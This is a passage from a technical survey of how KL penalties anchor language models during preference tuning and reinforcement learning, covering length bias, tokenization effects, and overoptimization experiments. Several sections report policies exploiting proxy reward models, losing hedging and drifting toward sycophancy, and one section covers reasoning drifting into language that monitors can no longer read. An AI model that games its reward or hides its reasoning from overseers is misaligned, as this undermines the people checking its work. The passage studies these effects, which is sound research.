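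SamPO also weakens the connection between DPO and the KL penalty, because DPO's derivation needs the log-ratio of the complete response and SamPO sums over only a random part of the longer answer. The comparison is evidence about quality and verbosity, not drift, since a policy that has drifted far from its reference can still produce answers of normal length.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) correct for length before further training. They take a model that has already been through DPO, sample several answers to each prompt, and use the model's own implicit reward to pick the best and worst as a new training pair. The answers with the highest rewards were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Some gap was to be expected, since the implicit reward is a sum over tokens that the policy sampled. They subtracted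 0.023 per character from the reward, a value chosen to bring the average gap as close to zero as possible. With this correction, the highest-reward answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the lowest-reward ones.

Training on the new pairs, with some of the original human preference data mixed in to limit forgetting, raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for a Zephyr model and 9.4 for a Llama 3 model. The DPO loss stayed the same, so the margin was still distorted for pairs with unequal lengths, and individual pairs can have large length gaps in either direction even when the average gap is near zero. Each round also used the previous round's policy as its reference, so the anchor didn't limit total drift from the original model.

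Some users want long answers, so *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* trains the reward model to separate an answer's quality from any length requested in the prompt. It also includes a version for DPO.

### When a length penalty changes something else

A correction for length can push the policy toward another change that the reward model also favours. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model using GRPO, with a learned reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.02. The experiments subtracted 0, 4 or 8 units of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

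| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change in confidence to lost hedging. Hedging takes words, so a policy under pressure to be brief drops its qualifications, and the reward model scores the result as confident. It is unclear from this run whether dropping qualifications also reduced accuracy, since shorter answers leave less room for reasoning. The KL term was present throughout and did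 not prevent the 15-point fall in TriviaQA accuracy.

They also looked for a link between length and sycophancy. Eight models responded to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore also favour sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs.

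In one theorem, Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that share a reward model, correction and evaluation data, and differ only in the reference policy. In one case the correction succeeds. In the others it improves quality but worsens another bias, moves the bias elsewhere with no benefit, or lowers quality. No test on the fixed evaluation data can distinguish these cases, even with access to the true reward. A developer can distinguish them by measuring what the trained policies write, provided they also track the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections, including that of Park and colleagues, and none reported enough to establish success in this sense.

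### One text, several token sequences

The number of tokens depends on both the text and the tokenizer. Suppose the policy gives a single-token word a probability of 20% and the reference gives it 10%, so the log-ratio is 0.69. If another tokenizer splits the word into three tokens and both models give the whole word the same probabilities as before, the three log-ratios still add up to 0.69, but their average is 0.23. Per-token figures are therefore not comparable between models with different tokenizers. The same problem can arise between languages within one model. If the tokenizer splits one language into smaller pieces, an equal change in the text will produce less divergence per token in that language.

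Most tokenizers also allow several token sequences for the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu et al., 2025) shows that even "Hello, world" can be encoded in hundreds of ways. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the *canonical* encoding, so the others never appear in training. But the model still assigns them some probability, and the probability of a text is the sum over all its encodings.

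This makes the divergence over tokens at least as large as the divergence over text. By the chain rule,

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{tokens}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{text}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy's spellings of the text}\,\|\,\text{reference's spellings})\big].$$

Suppose both models always write the same word. The reference writes it as one token 99% of the time and as two tokens 1% of the time, while the policy uses each tokenization half the time. The divergence over tokens is 1.61 nats and the divergence over text is zero, so the KL term would penalize the policy for a change that no reader could notice. The divergence over tokens is never smaller than the divergence over text, so the earlier bounds on behaviour remain valid when KL is computed over tokens.

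Developers usually score a text by its canonical encoding alone, as DPO does for the answers in its dataset. This omits the probability of the text's other encodings. Vieira and colleagues prove that restricting a model to canonical encodings brings it closer to the distribution of its training text by $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the share of its output that is already canonical. At $Z = 0.99$ the gain is 0.01 nats. The error in a text's log-ratio depends on how much the policy and the reference differ in the share of that text's probability they assign to its canonical encoding. If that share is 90% for the policy and 99% for the reference, the canonical log-ratio is too low by 0.095.

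### Re-encoding what the policy wrote

A larger error can occur when one program generates responses and passes only the text to another, which tokenizes it again for training. If the policy sampled "T" followed by "he", the trainer may score the single token "The", so the log-ratio is computed for a token sequence the policy did not sample. In the two-spelling example, retokenizing turns every sample into the single token, with a log-ratio of $\ln(0.5/0.99)$, or −0.68. The logged KL estimate would therefore be negative, although the true token-level KL is 1.61.

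Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much such changes affect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores answers with a checker instead of a learned reward model. They took one checkpoint of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was learning three-digit addition and computed an update on eight responses with the original tokens. They then split some tokens in two without changing the text and computed the update again. For comparison, they computed an update on a different batch.

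Updates on different batches of eight differ a great deal. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. Splitting the earliest possible token in each response had 1.65 times the effect of splitting the latest. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might accumulate over training instead of averaging out, though Dong and Qin measured this only within single checkpoints.

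Actual re-encoding changes far fewer tokens than the splitting experiments did. Dong and Qin had four models each write 2,048 responses in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. At most 5.2% of responses and 0.08% of tokens changed, compared with 3% of tokens in the mildest splitting experiment. Most of the changes also merged tokens that the policy had produced separately, rather than splitting tokens as the experiments did.

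The effect of splitting tokens on final accuracy was unclear. In 14 of 18 pairs of runs on grade-school mathematics, the run with the original tokens finished ahead of the run with a tenth of its tokens split. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. The preregistered analysis excluded two pairs and gave a clearer advantage of 2.9 points, but the researchers do not rely on it because the exclusion rule favoured the original tokens. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

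None of these updates included a KL term, so the 0.556 does not estimate how much re-encoding would change the anchor's pull. A KL penalty uses the same token probabilities and would act on the same wrong tokens, but the size of the effect would probably differ. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so the log-ratio is zero under any tokenization and re-encoding can't create a false penalty. Later, errors could appear wherever the two models treat an unusual tokenization differently. At the highest rate in the audit, a 10,000-token response would contain about eight affected tokens. Even an error of 1 nat on each would add up to about 8 nats, compared with a total of 100 nats for the whole response at 0.01 nats per token.

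Several recent training systems avoid the problem by keeping the token IDs that the policy sampled. This matters more for software agents, whose conversations often pass through chat templates and tool calls. In small tests by Dong and Qin, re-applying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. When the text changes, the log-ratio is computed for different text as well as different tokens.

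## Experiments that strengthen, weaken or remove the anchor

If the anchor works as intended, strengthening it should keep a policy closer to its reference and better protected from errors in the reward. Researchers can test this by training the same model several times, with different values of $\beta$ or with no penalty, and tracking divergence and quality. A larger $\beta$ has usually led to a smaller divergence, but an early large test suggested that it doesn't give a better policy at a given divergence.

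### Gold reward and proxy reward

Researchers need fresh judgements of quality throughout training to see when it starts to lower the true reward, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

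The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. They attribute the fall mainly to policies producing text unlike anything the proxy had learned from. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd).$$

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so gold reward peaked at a larger divergence and reached a higher value. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If we divide divergence and gold reward by their values at the peak, the coefficients cancel and each method has a single curve.

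| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gold reward gain, reinforcement learning | Gold reward gain, best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | below the start |

On these curves, stopping at a quarter of the ideal divergence loses much less reward than going to four times it. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, and it is an extrapolation far beyond the peak. The best-of-$n$ formula was tested more strictly. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

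Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small budget. The two-outcome bound also allows substantial changes in rare behaviours within a small budget.

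### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score at any given divergence was about the same at every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only made the run level off sooner.

On this finding, the penalty limits how far training goes but has little effect on how good the policy is at a given distance. Suppose one run has no penalty and passes 20 nats halfway through training, while another has a penalty that makes it level off at 20 nats. The two policies would have about the same gold score at 20 nats, so a developer could stop the first run there instead of using a penalty.

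However, the penalized policy would have a higher proxy score. This may be because, in the exact solution, the optimal policy for any $\beta$ has the highest proxy reward of all policies at its divergence, so a penalty favours policies that earn more proxy reward per nat. In these runs the extra proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so a developer who compared penalties by proxy reward at equal KL would have seen a benefit that wasn't real.

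A penalty still has a practical advantage, because the run can settle without anyone choosing when to stop it. But choosing $\beta$ is also a decision about how far the policy should move from the reference.

This evidence comes from one policy size and one proxy size, both 1.2 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO limited how far each update moved from the previous policy, which also slowed the drift from the starting model. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

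### The same curves for DPO, IPO and SLiC

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, still overoptimizes. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss is $\max(0, 1-\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the margin between the two log-ratios. Once $\rho$ reaches $1/\beta$, this loss is zero and training stops widening the margin. IPO's squared loss is lowest at the same value.

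GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy increased. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to larger KL divergence, and many of the runs with small $\beta$ reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the 92,000 training pairs. Their win rate then declined while the KL divergence kept growing.

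The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fit these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in the square root of the KL fit about as well as the formula, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as the KL grows, but they don't establish the exact shape of the curve. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

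IPO had a lower KL than DPO at the same $\beta$ and showed less overoptimization. This is partly by design, and it means that a $\beta$ of 0.1 does not anchor the two methods equally strongly. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further under every loss and started to get worse almost immediately.

That dependence on size seems to conflict with the earlier RLHF experiments, in which policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A likely explanation is that a DPO model is also its own reward model, so making it larger improves the reward as well as the policy. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the peak.

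A developer would have trouble finding the win rate's peak from the usual training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer was strongly related to the win rate. Adding the length term from Park and colleagues didn't remove the decline, so longer answers weren't the only cause. In a toy network trained on a single preference, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, a shift that the DPO loss is too weak to prevent.

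### How much divergence the data can support

If the anchor mostly determines where training stops, a developer needs to know where the peak is likely to be. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the useful divergence to the number of preference comparisons, $M$.

Their model has a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the pool relevant. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and has a KL budget of $K$ nats can then raise the average true reward by at most

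$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root limit on reward that Mroueh also derives. The other part comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above average.

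Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise the limit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like $\ln(pM)$. If $p$ is 0.01, the two terms are equal at 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons, 7.6 for 100,000 and 9.9 for a million. The budget therefore rises by only about 2.3 nats when the data grows tenfold. The rule can't give a budget for a real dataset, because $p$ is a stylized quantity whose real value nobody knows. If $p$ were 1, about 11,000 comparisons would support 10 nats, instead of the roughly one million needed when $p$ is 0.01.

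The rule also indicates how much divergence is useful more than how much is safe. The limit levels off beyond the recommended budget instead of falling, so the theory doesn't explain why true reward declines in practice.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could produce, either by best-of-$n$ selection or by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. With the smallest proxy and best-of-$n$, the predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, but a dependence on $\ln M$ explained almost as much, 99.0%. With the two larger proxies, the predicted formula fit better by a clearer margin. These results concern the height of the peak and don't test whether $\ln(pM)$ is the right budget. The experiments also didn't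 train a policy.

### A different $\beta$ for each pair

Another response is to vary the anchor's strength during training. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) propose $\varepsilon$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ separately for each preference pair.

The method estimates how the policy would differ under a slightly smaller or larger $\beta$. At the exact optimum, the policy's log-ratios to the reference are inversely proportional to $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. The method can therefore approximate a smaller $\beta$ by slightly enlarging the difference between the policy and the reference, and a larger $\beta$ by shrinking it. If a smaller $\beta$ would separate the chosen answer further from the rejected one and a larger $\beta$ would bring them closer, the method uses $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$ for that pair.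 In the opposite case it uses $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$, and otherwise it leaves $\beta$ unchanged. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next update. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta$ would halve in 70 updates if every pair lowered it.

For whole responses, this test would reduce to the sign of $\rho$. A pair would get a smaller $\beta$ if the policy has already moved in the right direction on it, and a larger one if the policy has moved in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues apply the approximation token by token, so the match isn't exact, but they find that the pairs given a larger $\beta$ have smaller margins. In DPO a larger $\beta$ also scales up the gradient, so raising it for a confusing pair makes the model learn more from that pair as well as holding the policy near its reference.

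The next table compares $\varepsilon$-DPO with other ways of loosening the anchor on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. $\beta$-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for a whole batch. TR-DPO replaces the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals or gradually blends the two.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% |
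| $\beta$-DPO | 43.4% | – |
| TR-DPO, periodic replacement | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, gradual blending | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| $\varepsilon$-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% |

Lee and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from other papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. $\beta$-DPO also beats DPO, even though it gives larger values of $\beta$ to pairs with large margins, which is nearly the reverse of $\varepsilon$-DPO's rule. The gains may come as much from changes in update size as from a better choice of where to allow drift.

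A second experiment is more informative about the anchor because it compares quality at equal divergence. Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on dialogue data at four starting values of $\beta$, with the automatic judge PairRM. The best $\varepsilon$-DPO model had a higher win rate than the best DPO model. TR-DPO drifted further than either and did not match $\varepsilon$-DPO's quality at the same KL. Quality at a given KL can therefore depend on the training method, even if changing a fixed penalty made no difference in the RLHF runs.

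### Resetting the reference

TR-DPO's extra drift is what the mathematics would predict. Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum and the resulting policy then becomes the new reference. With the same reward throughout, $k$ rounds give

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the policy that a single round with $\beta/k$ would have produced. In the police-station example with $\beta = 1$, the cheerful share goes from 10% to 23%, 45% and 69% over three rounds, and to 99.96% after ten. No round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its own reference, but the total divergence from the original model is 2.3 nats. A log that shows only the divergence from the latest reference would make this policy look tightly anchored throughout.

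In DPO, the loss flattens as the margin grows, which slows training. Resetting the reference to the current policy counters this by returning $\rho$ to zero and restoring the full gradient. Zhang and Ba's slowly moving reference also lets total drift accumulate.

Another remedy is to refresh the reward model. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who divides $d$ equally into $k$ rounds and collects new human feedback before each one. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds and the values of $d$ add up, the final gold reward is $b\,d\ln k$ higher than with a single round. With four rounds, the gold reward would be 2.4 times as high at the divergence where a single round peaks, and the new peak would be at four times that value of $d$. They derived this from their curves and didn't test it. On these assumptions, a policy could safely go much further from its starting point if the reward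 model were refreshed along the way.

### Preference tuning without the penalty

Some projects leave out the KL term. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) used PPO to train LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, with several penalties and with none. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, here about 0.2% of the model's parameters. A group of language models then compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

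| Penalty, at $\beta = 0.02$ | Win rate after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Sampled log-ratio ($k_1$) | 46.7% |
| $k_1$ with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| $k_3$ | 49.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

Removing the penalty increased the drift without lowering the win rate. By step 180 the true KL was about six times as high without a penalty as with $k_1$. The KL also grew quickly with the $k_3$ penalty, which is consistent with $k_3$ having an incorrect gradient when it is subtracted from the reward. With 805 test instructions, each win rate has a sampling error of nearly two percentage points. Using the same instructions for every model cancels some of that error, but the ranking of the penalties is still uncertain.

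Win rates rose with divergence and then declined, with the best at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats over a 200-token answer. Sun and colleagues recommend early stopping, which agrees with the earlier RLHF results. They think LoRA itself kept the policy from drifting too far because it leaves most weights unchanged. They couldn't afford to train all the weights without a penalty, so the study doesn't show whether LoRA or the short training did more to limit drift.

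They also checked the facts in biographies that the models wrote. The model before PPO got 39.7% of its claims right. After PPO with LoRA, the figure was 39.4% with the KL penalty and 38.4% without it. A published model trained with PPO on all its weights scored 34.5%. The unpenalized LoRA model also wrote longer biographies, averaging 218 tokens instead of 171. So the penalty slightly changed the model's behaviour in ways that the win rate didn't reflect.

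### Reasoning models and automatic checkers

Developers of reasoning models have other reasons to remove the anchor. When a program can check the final answer, the reward contains fewer errors for the model to exploit. Solving harder problems may also require the model to write quite differently from its reference. Finally, the penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for every response, which takes more computation and often more memory.

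Published recipes differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *LoongRL* (2025), which trains models to reason over long documents, keeps a KL coefficient of 0.001 to prevent "excessive policy deviation". *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, sets the coefficient to zero. Its stated reasons are that the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty, and that other studies had trained stably without one.

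Using a very small penalty is closer to removing it than it looks, because both leave plenty of room for drift. At a coefficient of 0.001, a drift of 100 nats over a response reduces the reward by only 0.1, while a correct answer earns 1 under a simple right-or-wrong reward. Models that diverge despite the penalty may therefore do so because it is weak, not because no penalty could restrain them. In the mathematics runs by Liu and colleagues, a properly implemented penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 did restrain the model, but it also eliminated more than 40% of the improvement in accuracy.

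*Gazal-R1* also loosened PPO-style clipping to let the model explore unlikely lines of reasoning, raising the upper limit on a token's probability ratio from the common 1.2 to 1.28. The difference compounds, so after 18 rounds at the limit, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 85%, rather than to 27% with the common limit.

Models trained without a KL term may still stay fairly close to where they started. Training can reinforce only responses that the model already produces, and if some of these are correct, it may only need to make them more common. The two-outcome bound implies that an always-correct policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at least 0.7 nats on a problem that the reference solves half the time, and at least 6.9 nats on one that it solves once in a thousand attempts.

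### Drift in the language of reasoning

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded, so the reasoning can become hard for people to follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study this problem in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They cite an evaluation of GPT-5 that found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in its reasoning. The problem matters for safety because people and other models read the reasoning to check what a system is doing.

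Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the forward KL from human language to the model, and they prove that it has no upper limit under RLVR. Drift is limited under supervised fine-tuning because that training pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts. They also prove that for any cap on language drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't restrain language drift without losing performance.

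The theorem is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the drift it requires can consist entirely of a change in how often the model is right. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model could write only the reasoning that people write when they are right, and answer correctly 99.9% of the time, with a drift of 0.37 nats. If people were right only 1% of the time, a model that was right 99% of the time would need a drift of 4.5 nats. The reasoning would be fully readable in both cases. The required drift becomes infinite only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, and only because forward KL penalizes dropping wrong answers. Under the usual reverse-KL anchor, a model could be correct every time with a drift of 4.6 nats from a reference that is right 1% of the time.

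The experiments are better evidence that readability can decline in practice. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, running RLVR five times and supervised fine-tuning five times on each model. They then had other language models predict each final answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

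Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then continued with invented questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems and had to learn something new. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The supervised models also learned from annotated solutions, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow. No comparison isolated the effect of the KL penalty, so we don't know how much an anchor would have helped.

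### A doubtful case of the anchor changing behaviour

An anchor could cause changes of its own, for example by discouraging the new wording that a better answer needs. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger KL penalty made summaries emotionally flatter. The variance of their sentiment scores was 0.210 for the reference model, and 0.184, 0.121 and 0.073 after PPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

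These numbers are hard to reconcile with a working anchor. A strong enough penalty should bring the variance back towards 0.210, but here the variance moved steadily away from that value. The paper doesn't report the final divergences, which might have shown whether the penalty worked. Krasitskii and colleagues also attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, but the figure in their table is the share of the penalty's own effect that is negative. The corresponding figure for PPO clipping is 75%. The result needs replication before it can count as evidence that anchors flatten tone.

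### Average quality and rare failures

Nearly all of these experiments measure average quality, which can hide a large change in a rare behaviour. Suppose a failure rises from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 100, and each failure makes the model lose a comparison it would otherwise have won half the time. The win rate falls by half a percentage point, well within the sampling error of a test with 256 or 805 prompts. A developer therefore can't use the peak of an overoptimization curve to find the divergence at which a rare failure becomes common.

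The judges can also have the same errors as the proxy. If a reward model and GPT-4 both give higher scores to confident answers, a policy that becomes overconfident will seem to improve under both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model can't capture the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, so real quality might peak earlier than in their curves.

The controlled comparisons used policies with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Their results on scale are mixed, since using a larger policy made little difference to the RLHF peak but reduced drift under DPO.

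## Where trained models differ from their references, token by token

To find where in a response two models differ, researchers feed both models a response that one of them wrote and compare the probabilities each gives to the next token at every position. Because both models read the same text, a difference at one position doesn't affect the measurement at the next. Neither a win rate nor a total divergence shows where the differences occur.

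### Comparing two models on the same text

The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used this method in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) to study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They measured the gap at each position with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

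This measure has the same value whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. That happened often in this study because the team mostly compared truncated distributions. At each step, the software kept only the most probable tokens that together held 70% of the probability.

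In the police-station example, raising the cheerful token from 10% to 50% gives a JS divergence of 0.102. The team counted positions above 0.1 as highly divergent, so this change would only just qualify. If training instead raised a failure token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the JS divergence would be 0.003, and truncation would usually remove the token and reduce the divergence to zero. A near-zero value therefore means the likely tokens kept roughly the same probabilities, but it gives almost no information about rare ones.

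### A small share of positions changes

The main comparison was between two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained with DAPO, the GRPO variant with no KL penalty and a looser upper clipping limit. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with a more constrained GRPO recipe. Each model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The JS divergence from the starting model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team found similar patterns in a Mistral model, in a smaller Qwen model with longer training, and on graduate-level science questions. Comparing the full distributions instead of the truncated ones didn't change the overall pattern.

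The two recipes differed in more than the KL penalty, so the gap between 83% and 98% can't isolate the penalty's effect. The team also compared two 7-billion-parameter runs that had no KL penalty and differed only in the clipping limit. The tighter limit left more positions unchanged but produced larger changes at the most affected positions.

The total divergence can also be large when most positions are unchanged. Suppose training changes only 20 positions in a 1,000-token response, raising one token's probability from 10% to 50% at each. The KL divergence of the whole response is then about 10 nats, the target Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text, although the average per token is only 0.01 nats.

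On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early divergence to the choice of an overall approach, and the late divergence to the answer's formatting and stopping point. Individual responses varied a lot, though, and large differences could appear anywhere in them. Token type predicted divergence poorly. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at highly divergent positions, yet the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences.

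Where the models differed, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the starting model. At highly divergent positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a starting probability below 1%. Across checkpoints from a 7-billion-parameter run, divergence grew throughout training, and fastest at the positions that had already changed most.

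Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32-billion-parameter model changed many more positions and raised divergence throughout the response. The source of the training text may explain much of this difference, because supervised fine-tuning used 42,000 examples distilled from another model, whereas reinforcement learning used text the model wrote itself. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast using token ranks. The trained model's token was the base model's first choice at 78.9% of positions after supervised fine-tuning and at 95.1% after GRPO. It was outside the base model's top three at 5.5% of positions after supervised fine-tuning and at 0.2% after GRPO.

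Reinforcement learning sometimes favors tokens that were unlikely before training. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the JS method to several training methods, including RLRT, which aims to encourage exploration. At highly divergent positions, the model's first choice was a token with a starting probability below 0.1% over ten times as often after RLRT as after the other methods.

### Swapping a few tokens

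To test whether the few changed positions matter, the Qwen team generated answers using both models. In the first version, the starting model generated the text, but the team sampled the next token from the trained model wherever the JS divergence exceeded a small threshold. The second version reversed the models' roles. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. The swap counts exclude cases where both models picked the same token.

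| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleRL | 3.9% (38) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Starting model | 5.0% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Starting model | DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Starting model | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 competition, taking 13 tokens per response from SimpleRL raised the starting model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%. That is slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%, but a gap this small on 30 problems is probably noise.

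The recovery is unsurprising in some ways, because the mixture is close to the trained model by construction. It follows the trained model wherever the two models clearly differ, and elsewhere they nearly agree. For a swapping rule based on KL, the team proves that the mixture's total divergence from the trained model is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900 unswapped tokens, this bound is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee equal accuracy. The experiment shows that the remaining differences barely affected accuracy, and that few swaps were needed.

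Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so no single token was decisive. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, because all the later text depended on them. The starting model's tokens that lowered accuracy mostly looked reasonable, and many would seem interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, so someone who inspected the changes one at a time could easily conclude that training had done nothing important.

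The team also tried weighting tokens by divergence during training. Giving more weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving more weight to those changing least raised it to 44.9%, so this experiment doesn't show that training should favor the most divergent tokens.

The DAPO results are the most relevant to the anchor because the model was trained with no KL penalty. It stayed almost identical to its starting point at more than four-fifths of positions, while its accuracy rose more than fivefold. A model can therefore stay close to its reference at most positions without a KL penalty, and that closeness doesn't imply similar behaviour. If a developer finds that a penalized model matches its reference at 90% of positions, they can't attribute the match to the penalty without comparing it to an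 otherwise identical run with no penalty.

### From mathematics to chat models

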